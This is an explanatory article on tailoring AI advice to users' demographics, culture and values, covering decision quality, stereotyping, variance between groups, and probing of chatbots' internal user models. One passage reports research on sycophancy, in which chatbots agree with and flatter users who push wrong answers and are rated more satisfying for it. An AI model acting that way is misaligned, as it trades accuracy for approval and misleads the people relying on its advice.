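# Personalised and culturally adapted AI recommendations: the risks of encoding demographic preferences into decision models

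## What it means to tailor AI advice to a person's group, culture or values

Personalisation means that a system automatically changes its answer based on information it holds or infers about the person asking. Chatbots do this, as do recommender systems that choose which films or products to show. A few models estimate what a person who can no longer choose would have chosen. The information may be a wish the person typed, a label such as age, race or country, or a cue in the way they write. Many disputes about personalised advice are about whether the system has learned something about the person or only assumed it from their group.

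An American high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider, and says nothing else, gets a generic answer, probably a list of famous and selective institutions. If the student adds that they are Black, the list may shift towards historically Black colleges and universities, which date from before 1964 and exist mainly to educate Black Americans. Giving a model a person's group labels so that its output fits them is called demographic conditioning. If another student doesn't mention race but says they volunteer with an organisation that mostly serves Black communities in large cities, the list may shift the same way. Adapting to an identity the system has inferred is called implicit personalisation. These three versions follow an example in *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024), a study of race and chatbot recommendations. In a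 fourth version, the student writes that they want to study marine biology, finish with little debt and live within three hours of home, and the chatbot builds its list from those stated values.

None of these lists is obviously wrong. A student who mentions being Black may have done so to hear about historically Black colleges. The volunteer may be white, or may be Black and not want race to be considered. Even the student who spelled out their values may not have thought of everything that will matter to them in two years.

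### From a signal to a decision

The same steps connect the student's message to the university they eventually attend. The system picks up a signal about the user, such as a declared race, the name of a charity or a sentence about debt, and uses it to estimate what the user wants. A chatbot need not spell out this estimate anywhere. A language model samples its answer from the responses that are likely given the whole prompt, so a stray detail can shift the answer without any visible reasoning about the student. The estimate changes the answer, and the person then makes a decision, which may or may not take the advice into account.

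Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The model may infer the wrong race from the charity where a student volunteers. It may infer the right race but misjudge the student's preferences, for example if the student wants a conservatory and cares little who else attends. It may judge the preferences correctly but recommend a college that does not teach the subject. And a student may receive an excellent list but apply where their friends are applying. An experiment in which race changes a list of universities therefore shows an effect on the model's answers, but not whether anyone enrolled somewhere else as a result, which is harder to study.

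A system can also use a person's country as the signal for tailoring advice. Cultural adaptation means shifting a model's answers towards the values or customs of a country or community. To judge whether the shift went in the right direction, researchers need to know what people there think. The World Values Survey, a network of social scientists, has run representative national surveys of people's values and beliefs in almost 100 countries since 1981. Researchers often use its results to test whether a model's answers match those of a population.

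### Three kinds of question

How much a person's group, culture or values should affect an AI's answer depends on the question. Some questions have one right answer, such as the factorial of six, which is 720. A chatbot might sensibly explain this differently to a child and to an engineer, but it should give both the same number.

Other questions have several defensible answers, and the best one depends on what the person values. In medicine, these are called preference-sensitive decisions. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient who may reasonably forgo chemotherapy if avoiding severe short-term side effects matters more to them than some extra time alive. Choosing a university is another such decision. A person's identity might be relevant to these choices, but only as a clue to what they care about.

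In other cases, a fact about the person changes the correct answer. Aspirin is a reasonable suggestion for an adult with a fever but a dangerous one for a child, because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, so a pregnant woman and her brother need different answers about it. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, the computer scientist Elaine Rich (1979) described a related case in which someone phones a drug company about one of its products, and the right information depends on whether the caller is a doctor, a patient or a regulator. The medical examples don't require any guess about taste. A pregnant woman should hear about the birth defects whatever her values are, and a system that ignored her pregnancy to treat everyone alike would be making a mistake.

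A single request for college advice can involve all three. The application deadline is the same for everyone, the fee at a state university may depend on where the student lives, and whether a small college would suit them depends on their preferences.

Users seem to make a similar distinction, if loosely. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans in 2025 which of 60 chatbot requests they would want personalised. Sixty-six per cent wanted personalisation when asking what to make for dinner, and 21% when asking for a Python function to calculate a factorial. Overall, the figure was 47.7% for subjective questions and 33.8% for objective ones. A third is surprisingly high for questions with a right answer, but participants could have been thinking of their occupation or how they like things explained, which is quite different from wanting the facts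 to vary with their race.

### What makes a decision good

To tell whether personalised advice has helped someone decide, we need a measure of decision quality, which is how well a choice fits the facts and the person's own values. The idea comes from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets, videos and programs that help patients choose between treatments. In that setting, Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues judge decision quality by how well patients understand the facts and how closely their treatment matches what they want from it.

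Mass General's *Decision Quality* describes how to measure this with two scores, one for patients' knowledge and one for how well their treatment matches their goals. The knowledge score is the share of factual questions a patient answers correctly. For the match with goals, a statistical model uses patients' stated goals and any relevant medical facts to predict the probability that each patient has the treatment. Patients count as matched if their probability is above 0.5 and they had the treatment, or if it is 0.5 or lower and they did not. The score is the share of patients in the sample who are matched. Because the model learns what a goal implies from the treatments other patients with that goal received, even this measure of how well care fits the individual relies on a group pattern. Of the 86 trials that Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues reviewed, 59 tested knowledge and only 13 tested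 agreement between values and choice, with little consistency in how they did it.

The outcome of a decision is a poor measure of its quality. A patient who understands the odds, chooses surgery and suffers a rare complication has had bad luck, but may still have made a good decision. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues compare such a decision to a bet, which one should judge by the odds.

An adviser's confidence about what people want is also no substitute for asking them. The Massachusetts researchers asked patients, and health-care providers who regularly worked with such patients, to pick the three most important goals in breast cancer surgery. Keeping the breast was among the goals picked by 71% of providers but only 7% of patients.

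User satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether advice suits a person, although companies can collect ratings by the million. One reason is that people are poor judges of how much they know. Sepucha, Fagerlin and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Feeling Informed Relate to Being Informed?*, surveyed 2,575 Americans aged 40 and over who had recently made a common medical decision. Thirty-six per cent rated themselves ten out of ten for being informed, but overall, how informed people felt was unrelated to their scores on factual questions. Those who felt better informed did tend to trust their doctor more. Pursuing satisfaction can also distort the advice itself. Junewicz et al. (2015) warn that hospitals seeking high patient-satisfaction scores may grant requests for unnecessary and even harmful treatment.

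Chatbots have a version of this problem called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the accurate version, or had its help with an email, found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings from different conversations, so the study doesn't show that people disliked being corrected on any particular point. But a company choosing between these assistants on ratings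 alone would have passed over the most accurate one.

People can rate advice highly without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 rated its advice far higher than others rated advice from a fellow participant. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. People don't always prefer sycophantic advice, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no preference for more sycophancy across 30 decision tasks and 1,500 participants, and AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Approval and quality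 may well coincide in tasks like those, but one would have to measure quality to find out.

### Stereotyping and discrimination

Stereotyping is applying a belief about a group to one of its members regardless of evidence about that member. For example, a chatbot stereotypes a woman if she says she has traded shares for ten years and it suggests, because she is a woman, that she start with a savings account. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. Erin Beeghly, according to Puddifoot's (2026) *Book Review* of Beeghly's *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, counts any judgment of a person by group membership as stereotyping, and then asks which cases are wrong and why. That definition includes even harmless guesses. The narrower one focuses on the failure that matters most for advice, which is continuing to rely on a belief about the group after the person has provided better evidence.

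Discrimination can be direct or indirect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry gives an example of each. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of their group, as when an employer who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that treats everyone alike serves some groups worse. For example, an employer may never consider race but hire only people with a high-school diploma, in a place where fewer Black people than white people have finished high school.

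Wang and colleagues apply the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination to chatbots. A stereotyped answer can discriminate directly, and a generic one can discriminate indirectly if supposedly neutral advice suits white users better than Black ones, although some writers would reserve the word "discrimination" for the direct kind. Switching personalisation off doesn't solve the problem, because the student who doesn't mention race avoids the risk of a stereotyped answer but risks getting generic advice that suits other users better.

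Philosophers also disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because of" a trait. Some say the trait must be one of the discriminator's motives, but it is hard to know what that would mean for a chatbot. Others say the trait only has to causally explain the treatment, which is usually checked by asking whether the person would have been treated the same without it. Experiments on AI mostly follow the causal account, for the practical reason that a researcher can change one word in a prompt, keep the rest the same and compare the answers.

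### From Grundy to chatbots with memory

Computer scientists once deliberately built stereotypes into their programs. Rich presented Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. The argument for stereotypes was practical. Questioning each user would take too long, and people describe themselves unreliably, so a program should form an impression from a few facts and correct it later, as a librarian does with a stranger.

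Grundy did this with explicit rules. A stereotype was a list of traits, most with a value from −5 to +5 and each with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Every new user started as ANY-PERSON, a stereotype with middling values and very low confidence, which was an early version of the generic answer. Certain events then triggered other stereotypes. For example, typing the name John triggered the MAN stereotype, which predicted a tolerance for violence and little interest in romance. If two stereotypes disagreed on a numerical trait, Grundy took an average weighted by confidence.

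John also described himself as Jewish. Grundy inferred from this that his politics were liberal, and so suggested a novel about a Catholic girl who nearly becomes a nun. John did not want it. Grundy then went through its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, found that John had no interest in the relationship of man to God, and revised its record of him. Grundy freely used assumptions about groups, but evidence about John overrode them.

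Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They said they might like 102 of the 141 novels it chose using its model of them (72%), against 54 of 114 random picks (47%). Random picks are a weak baseline, since a librarian who knew nothing about a reader would offer something popular. The model also drew on users' reactions to earlier suggestions, so the figures do not show how much guessing from a name improved the suggestions. Rich also reported that Grundy predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science for ten users, and nine had it. The tenth definitely did not, despite fitting three separate stereotypes that predicted it.

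A few years later, Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that a single model of the typical user is often not enough, because people vary too much. From the 1990s on, recommender systems took this further, mostly by replacing hand-written types with records of behaviour. In collaborative filtering, the best-known method, the program finds customers whose past ratings or purchases resemble a given customer's and suggests what those customers liked. Nobody has to write a MAN stereotype for this, but men and women may still get different suggestions if their habits differ. Advertising and web search also adopted personalisation.

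Chatbots returned user modelling to conversation, where the field began, according to Kobsa (1993). They can draw on more information than Grundy could. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* lists the user's own prompts, the developer's standing instructions, the current conversation, settings, further training of the model, and long-term memory, which stores details from earlier chats for use in later answers. Some of those details come from the user and others are inferred. As an example of a bad inference, the Forum describes a system that records a user as poor because of the region they live in. Grundy would have asked John about such an inference when he turned down the book.

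## How much a group label reveals about one person's preferences

Grundy's inference about John's politics may have been reasonable, even though John did not want the book. How well such inferences work across many users depends on how much members of a group differ from one another, compared with how much the groups differ on average. Statisticians can measure both, and the ratio between them limits what demographic conditioning can achieve. A more capable model can't overcome this limit, because the label doesn't contain the missing information.

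### Splitting the variance

Suppose a college adviser wants to know how much students care about staying close to home, on a scale from 0 to 10. The students come from two equally large groups. Group A's average is 6 and group B's is 4, so the average for everyone is 5. Within each group, the answers have a standard deviation of 3. The square of that figure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and it divides exactly into two parts:

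total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

Each group's mean lies one point from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 1. The variance within groups is 3 squared, or 9. The total variance is 10, so the group label "explains" 10% of it in the statistical sense.

If an adviser knows only a student's group, the guess that minimises the average squared error is the group's mean. For any guess *c*, the average squared error across the group equals the group's variance plus (group mean − *c*)², and the second term is zero only when *c* is the mean. Suppose the variance is 9 within each group and 10 across all students, whose overall mean is 5. Guessing the group's mean gives an average squared error of 9, compared with 10 for guessing 5 without the label. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, falls from 3.16 to 3.00 points, or by about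 5%. In general, a label that explains a share *s* of the variance cuts the typical error by 1 − √(1 − *s*), so it would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve the error.

If the answers follow a bell curve, the label also makes the guess worse for about 43% of students. In group B, for example, it moves the guess from 5 to 4, which is more accurate for students below 4.5 but less accurate for everyone above. About 32% of the time, a random member of group B will care more about staying near home than a random member of group A.

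Guessing the mean also gives every member of a group the same answer, when their real answers vary a lot. This flattening results from averaging, so even an unbiased model would produce it. Language models may flatten people more or less than averaging does. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measure flattening with a homogenisation rate, the share of users whose predicted answers are closer to their group's typical answers than their real answers are.

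### From a guess to a recommendation

An adviser usually has to recommend something, which can make small differences between groups matter more. Suppose students must choose between college X and college Y. The two groups are again equal in size, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer X. The label explains about 9% of the variance in this preference, similar to the last example. The table shows the percentage of students who are recommended the college they prefer.

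| Rule | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend X to all | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Recommend X to group A and Y to group B | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Ask a question that identifies the preference 85% of the time | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Using the label raises the overall share of students who get the right recommendation by ten percentage points. All the gains and losses are in group B. Out of 100 students in that group, the 60 who prefer Y now get the right recommendation, while the 40 who prefer X lose the one they would have got if the adviser hadn't known their group.

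The label helps here only because the two groups have different majorities. If 55% of group B preferred X, X would be the best recommendation for both groups, so the label would not change the recommendation, even though the groups would still differ by 15 points.

Asking the question leads to the right recommendation for 85 of the 100 students in group B, including 34 of the 40 who prefer X. It leads to the wrong one for nine students who prefer Y and would have got the right recommendation from the label. But once a student has answered, the adviser can ignore the label. Among 1,000 students in group A, 255 of the 300 who prefer Y give an answer that indicates Y, and so do 105 of the 700 who prefer X. An answer that indicates Y is therefore right 71% of the time, even in a group that mostly prefers X. An adviser who recommended X anyway would be stereotyping, and would usually be wrong.

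A bad question can be worse than a label, though. One that identified preferences only 60% of the time would suit fewer people than the group rule. Questions also take up the user's time, which was one of Rich's reasons for using stereotypes.

### How much values differ between countries

The shares in these examples are invented, but researchers have measured real ones, most often for countries. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, analysed the World Values Survey answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. For each question, they calculated the share of the variance that lies between countries, then averaged the shares by topic. The last column below applies the formula from the first example to those averages.

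| Topic | Share of variance between countries | Fall in typical error from knowing the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |

Country is a moderately useful clue to someone's views on sex or religion and a poor one to their views on science. The importance people attach to family hardly varied between countries. Even on the topics with the largest national differences, views varied more within countries than between them. Grouping people by town, region or broad cultural zone produced much the same ranking of topics by how much groups differed.

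These figures probably understate how much country matters, because people don't always answer a survey question the same way twice, and this noise counts as variance within countries. Combining many answers from each person would reduce the noise.

Research on broader values has found a similar pattern. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) used three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, to compare how important people consider values such as autonomy and conformity. It found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but that differs between cultures. Palikot and colleagues report that being devout was an exception to the general similarity, with differences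 between countries making up about 25% of the variation.

People in different countries could agree that a value matters but mean different things by it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by asking people for examples of values in practice. For most examples, variation within countries was again larger than variation between them, and people could usually match examples from another country to the right value. Personality varies even less by country. In *Personality traits across countries*, country explained an average of 1.8% of the variance in 30 traits, and a person's sex explained between 0% and 8%.

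This may seem surprising partly because most published research describes differences between groups and neglects similarities, as *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) points out. With tens of thousands of respondents, a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to help much in predicting what one person thinks.

The split could also change over time. The psychologist Greenfield (2013) argued from theory that cities, the internet and formal education have probably made people within countries more different from each other and countries more alike, so studies from earlier decades might have found a larger share between countries. Palikot and colleagues cite later evidence that values about tolerance and self-expression have moved apart between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have become more similar.

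People's values can follow a pattern even when country explains only a small share of the variation in them. *Endogenous Partitions*, a study of World Values Survey data from 81 countries, sorted people into groups by their answers instead of their traits. It measured "antagonism", which rises with the distance between a person's answers and those of others in the same group. Sorting by answers reduced antagonism about ten times as much as sorting by traits such as gender. The method picks the groups that reduce antagonism most, so it was bound to beat gender, but not necessarily by so much. In the United States, the groups mostly reflected religious and moral values. Such a group would be a useful label for an adviser, but the adviser would have to ask about a user's values to know which group they belonged to.

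### Predicting individual people

A good model might predict much more from several labels together than the shares of variance for single labels suggest. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The raters had judged how intimate, offensive, polite or positive texts were, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe, and had given their age, gender, race and education.

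The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict each person's rating of each text. One version received only the text. The other three also received the rater's four demographic labels, the rater's ID number, or both. On new texts rated by people whose other ratings were in the training data, the labels improved predictions a little, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the labels to the ID number brought no substantial further gain. When the raters were also new, the labels made almost no difference.

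Group labels improved predictions for familiar raters but not for new ones, apparently because some combinations of labels occur only once. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree. His four labels identify him individually, so the model can use them to predict his ratings from how he rated other texts. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with unique and common combinations, and found the largest gains for the unique ones and no consistent gain for the common ones. They mention the possibility that people with rare combinations have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly, but that would not explain why the benefit disappeared with new raters.

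In most of the five tasks, the model had few people to learn from. In the second test for offensiveness, it was trained on only 183 raters, so it could have missed a real but weak pattern. The sentiment task gave the same result with 1,036 training raters, although all of them were over 50. However, Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) got better predictions from demographics than from ID numbers, using different data and a different kind of model.

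*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on values. The researchers turned the World Values Survey into short statements, such as one denying life after death, and asked language models which statements a particular respondent had chosen. The full data covered 93,279 people, and the researchers set aside 800 of them for testing.

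With no information about the person, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked the right statement 54.8% of the time. This rose to 60.3% when it was given 31 demographic facts, including country, religion, income and the parents' education. Giving it 50 of the person's answers to other questions instead helped about as much (60.6%), and giving it 200 answers raised accuracy to 63.5%. But a rule that ignored the person and always picked the most common answer in the survey was right 65.0% of the time.

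GPT-4o's failure to beat that rule reflects the model's limits more than those of the information it had, since it was not given the survey's totals. Results from models trained on the survey are a better guide to how much each kind of information helps prediction. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on demographic facts, it reached 67.4% accuracy, about 2.5 points higher than always guessing the most common answer. When they trained it on people's own answers and gave it 200 of them, it reached 73.5%, 8.5 points above the same baseline. The 31 demographic facts are also far more than a chatbot usually has about anyone, and some, such as religion, are close to being values themselves.

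Giving a model more of a person's answers doesn't always help, and few people would answer 200 questions before asking a chatbot about universities. On economic values, GPT-4o scored 58.0% with 200 of the person's answers and 58.3% with none, while on religious values its score rose from 37.2% without the answers to 72.8% with them. When it had to distinguish degrees of agreement, such as "agree" from "strongly agree", it scored lower with 200 answers (35.6%) than with demographic facts alone (40.7%). A few well-chosen questions might be more useful than a long record. This is part of the appeal of value profiles, which are short written summaries of what a person cares about.

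### When the group is too small

If one label is too crude, a system can combine several and treat the user as, say, a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree. These combinations, which researchers call intersectional groups, can capture patterns that the separate labels miss, since Black women's views are not necessarily an average of Black people's views and women's views. But each added label leaves fewer people from whom to estimate what the group typically wants.

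In the example about staying close to home, knowing a group's true mean reduces the squared error by 1, from 10 to 9. If the adviser has to estimate that mean from a random sample of *n* members, chance error in the sample adds 9/*n* on average. With three people, it adds 3, and the adviser would do better to ignore the label. With nine people, the reduction and the added error cancel out. For a label that explains only 2% of the variance, the break-even point is 49 people.

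Many intersectional groups in AI research are smaller than that. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reused three of the rating tasks from Orlikowski and colleagues to test whether 23 language models could reproduce the judgments of particular groups. Its categories for gender, age, race and education allow 144 combinations, but the offensiveness task had only 251 raters, fewer than two per combination on average, so the study never combined more than two labels.

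Dividing raters by even one label can leave very few people in each group for a given text. In the offensiveness data, four men and four women rated one of the comments. The men's ratings were all at or just below the middle of the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. Both sexes gave the same average rating. Four people per group are too few to tell whether women in general were more divided about this comment, and a model that learned only the averages would miss any such division.

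Statisticians often handle small samples by pulling a group's estimate towards the wider average. In the earlier example, the best weight for the group's own mean is *n*/(*n* + 9), so with a sample of three, the group's mean gets a quarter of the weight and the overall average gets the rest. This reduces errors, but it also gives members of the smallest groups something close to the generic answer, which may suit them worst.

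### Preferences that reflect past constraints

A large sample can still mislead if people's past choices reflect what they could afford or what others allowed them to do. Suppose 60 of 100 students in group B have been choosing college Y, but 20 of them only because they could not afford X. If the university then introduces a grant that covers the difference, 60 of the 100 would choose X. Recommending Y to group B would now suit only 40 of them, and recommending X to everyone would suit more. Yet in a test on the old records, the group rule would still look right 60% of the time. If students follow its advice, their choices will become new records in which group B appears to prefer Y.

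In that case, the students wanted X all along, and asking them would have revealed it. But sometimes the constraint changes what people want. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, and Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A student whose family has never been able to pay for housing away from home may have stopped thinking about distant colleges, and may sincerely say she wants to live at home. Her stated values would then reflect the same constraint as the group's records.

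An adviser who overruled her on these grounds would be making another guess from her background, and a rather condescending one. The adviser would do better to tell her about the grant and ask again. If she still wants to live at home, the adviser should help her find a college nearby.

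## How AI systems learn or guess who the user is

A chatbot that gives students different college advice depending on their demographic group may be using what a student said about their group, or it may be responding to details the student gave for some other reason. Either way, the information usually reaches the model as part of its input. A language model does not retain anything between conversations by itself, so a chatbot's "memory" is software that inserts text about the user alongside the new message.

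### Signals in the input

Users disclose information about themselves most deliberately in declared profiles, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, where they can describe themselves and how they want it to respond. But they may not intend that information to be used for every purpose. A nurse who gives her age and job so that the chatbot will skip basic medical explanations may not expect her age to affect the salary it tells her to ask for.

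ChatGPT saves some memories when the user asks it to and others when it identifies a detail as useful. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

ChatGPT can use past conversations without the user asking it to remember them. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has extracted context from users' chat histories for later use. A version from June 2026 keeps a summary up to date as time passes. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users wrote or shared most of this material for whatever they were doing at the time. In one failure OpenAI describes, a user who once asked for dinner suggestions in Singapore gets a list of Singaporean takeaways after returning home. ChatGPT may list sources below a reply, but OpenAI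 warns that they may not include everything that shaped the reply.

An AI system can get a user's name from their account, a saved memory or the signature on a letter they want checked. People rarely give their names to disclose their sex or race, but a name can suggest both. Dialect is even harder to withhold because it is part of the wording of the request. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I done had unexplained weight loss", a form found in African American Vernacular English. Some people who are not Black also speak this dialect, and not all Black Americans do.

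Users also mention foods, hobbies and jobs, usually because they want help with them. If a model processes speech directly, the user's voice may suggest an age, sex or region, whether or not the user wants it to.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model may represent a user's gender without ever mentioning it. To check, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, there are 24 layers and each list has 2,880 numbers. The researchers give the model many conversations in which users state their gender, record one layer's numbers at the last token, and calculate a weighted sum:

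score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The *h*s are the numbers that make up the model's activity. The researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the score is positive for women and negative for men, then test the probe on new conversations. If it still separates women from men, the model's activity contains information about gender that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers call this a linear representation because the weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found such directions in several open chatbots and called them a "User Model".

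In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and class on four open models, using 2,500 prompts in which users stated all three. They also put other people in these prompts, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting a word like "woman". They then applied the same probes to users who had stated none of the three.

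In Magistral, a French model, the probes still gave a typically female first name a higher "woman" score than a typically male one 98.9% of the time. When users mentioned only their job, the gender scores closely followed the share of women in that occupation in the United States, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class scores followed wages less closely (0.40 to 0.70). In OLMo, whose training data is public, the gender scores for jobs and sports also tracked how often women appeared in those roles in the training texts.

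Finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed the model's internal activity while it was writing. Pushing the activity along the race direction shifted the model's guesses about whether a user's parents came from Nigeria or France. The direction can therefore affect an answer, at least when the question is about the user's background.

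Researchers couldn't probe GPT-5's internal activity, which is not public, but they could compare its answers. It declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when it had to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female job, it chose the male one 82.7% of the time if its memory included sports associated with men, and 62.5% of the time if it included sports associated with women. A test that only stated the user's gender would have missed this difference. However, GPT-5 may never have inferred a gender, and the sports may have affected its choice of job more directly.

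### When interests contradict a stated identity

Users can mention interests that don't match the stereotype of their group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 artificial conversations to study such cases. Each began with an introduction that stated the user's age, gender, race or socio-economic status, or gave no such information. In six further rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these topics were neutral, such as bread, while others matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users.

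The researchers tested three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. At several points in the conversations, they inserted an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and applied a probe that could also return "no information". When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama, the rates were 24.6% and zero.

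The models' answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when one user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the influence of stereotypes but did not always remove it. When white or non-binary users discussed interests associated with another group, the probe on Gemma returned the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one only 24% to 39%. Llama retained stated identities better, but its probe still returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. These readings may overstate what the models represent in ordinary use, since the unfinished sentence prompts a guess. The probes on Llama and Gemma also drifted towards "child", even in neutral conversations with users who hadn't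 given their age.

To correct the representation, the researchers multiplied the probe's weights for the stated group by a constant and added them to the model's activity. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the stated group as the most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. If the constant was too large, the answer degenerated into the name of the group. The method failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions, like the one about the festival.

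Removing a demographic signal from a model's internal activity may work better than instructing the model to ignore demographics. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared models' internal activity in matched conversations with and without a demographic cue. In some conditions, the size of the difference closely tracked how much the cue changed the films the model recommended. They then averaged the difference across conversations and removed that component while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen3-8B, this moved recommendations away from the cued ones up to 9.2 times as far as the instruction did. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes made the cue's effect slightly stronger.

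The removal wasn't always precise. In one test on Qwen3-8B, removing the race signal reduced age-related recommendations almost as much as race-related ones. Yan and colleagues also can't tell whether the signal represents race or just the subject of the cue. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa, for example, has given a hint about their race but has also brought up a holiday.

### What models infer from real conversations

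Real users rarely mention six stereotypical interests in a row. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, 7,481 real chatbot conversations and asked it to guess seven attributes of each user. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models usually beat simple guessing, but only slightly. The researchers turned off Kimi's reasoning mode and gave it one conversation at a time, so a chatbot with years of someone's chats might do considerably better.

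They also had three models, the newest being Qwen3.6 27B, read a conversation and then answer questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher salaries, and those about job hunting with lower ones.

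Because groups tend to discuss different topics, a model could treat them differently without estimating characteristics such as age. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. An instruction not to base advice on the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions.

### How the choice of cue changes the result

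Most studies of bias use only one cue to signal a user's identity, often a name or an explicit statement. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six. Four came from using a name or an explicit statement, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The other two were sets of past conversations, one written by real people and one generated by language models. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on four tasks: giving advice, checking medical claims, judging who was at fault in disputes from Reddit, and writing about political issues.

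There were 24 comparisons for each cue, counting the five kinds of advice separately and testing for differences by age, gender and race. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of them, while names in the system prompt did so in only one. An auditor's conclusion about how widespread the bias is would therefore depend on which of these cues they used.

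Real past conversations, the most natural of the six cues, produced differences in nine comparisons. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those. In the Reddit disputes, past conversations often went with higher accuracy for Black users and lower accuracy for white users, while explicit statements had the opposite effect. However, the study used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, which may explain some of these differences.

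The models' answers were nonetheless highly correlated across cues, at 0.91 to 0.96. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a question about a serious symptom will usually get a "yes, see a doctor" whatever the cue. Such agreement raises the correlation without showing how identity affects the answer.

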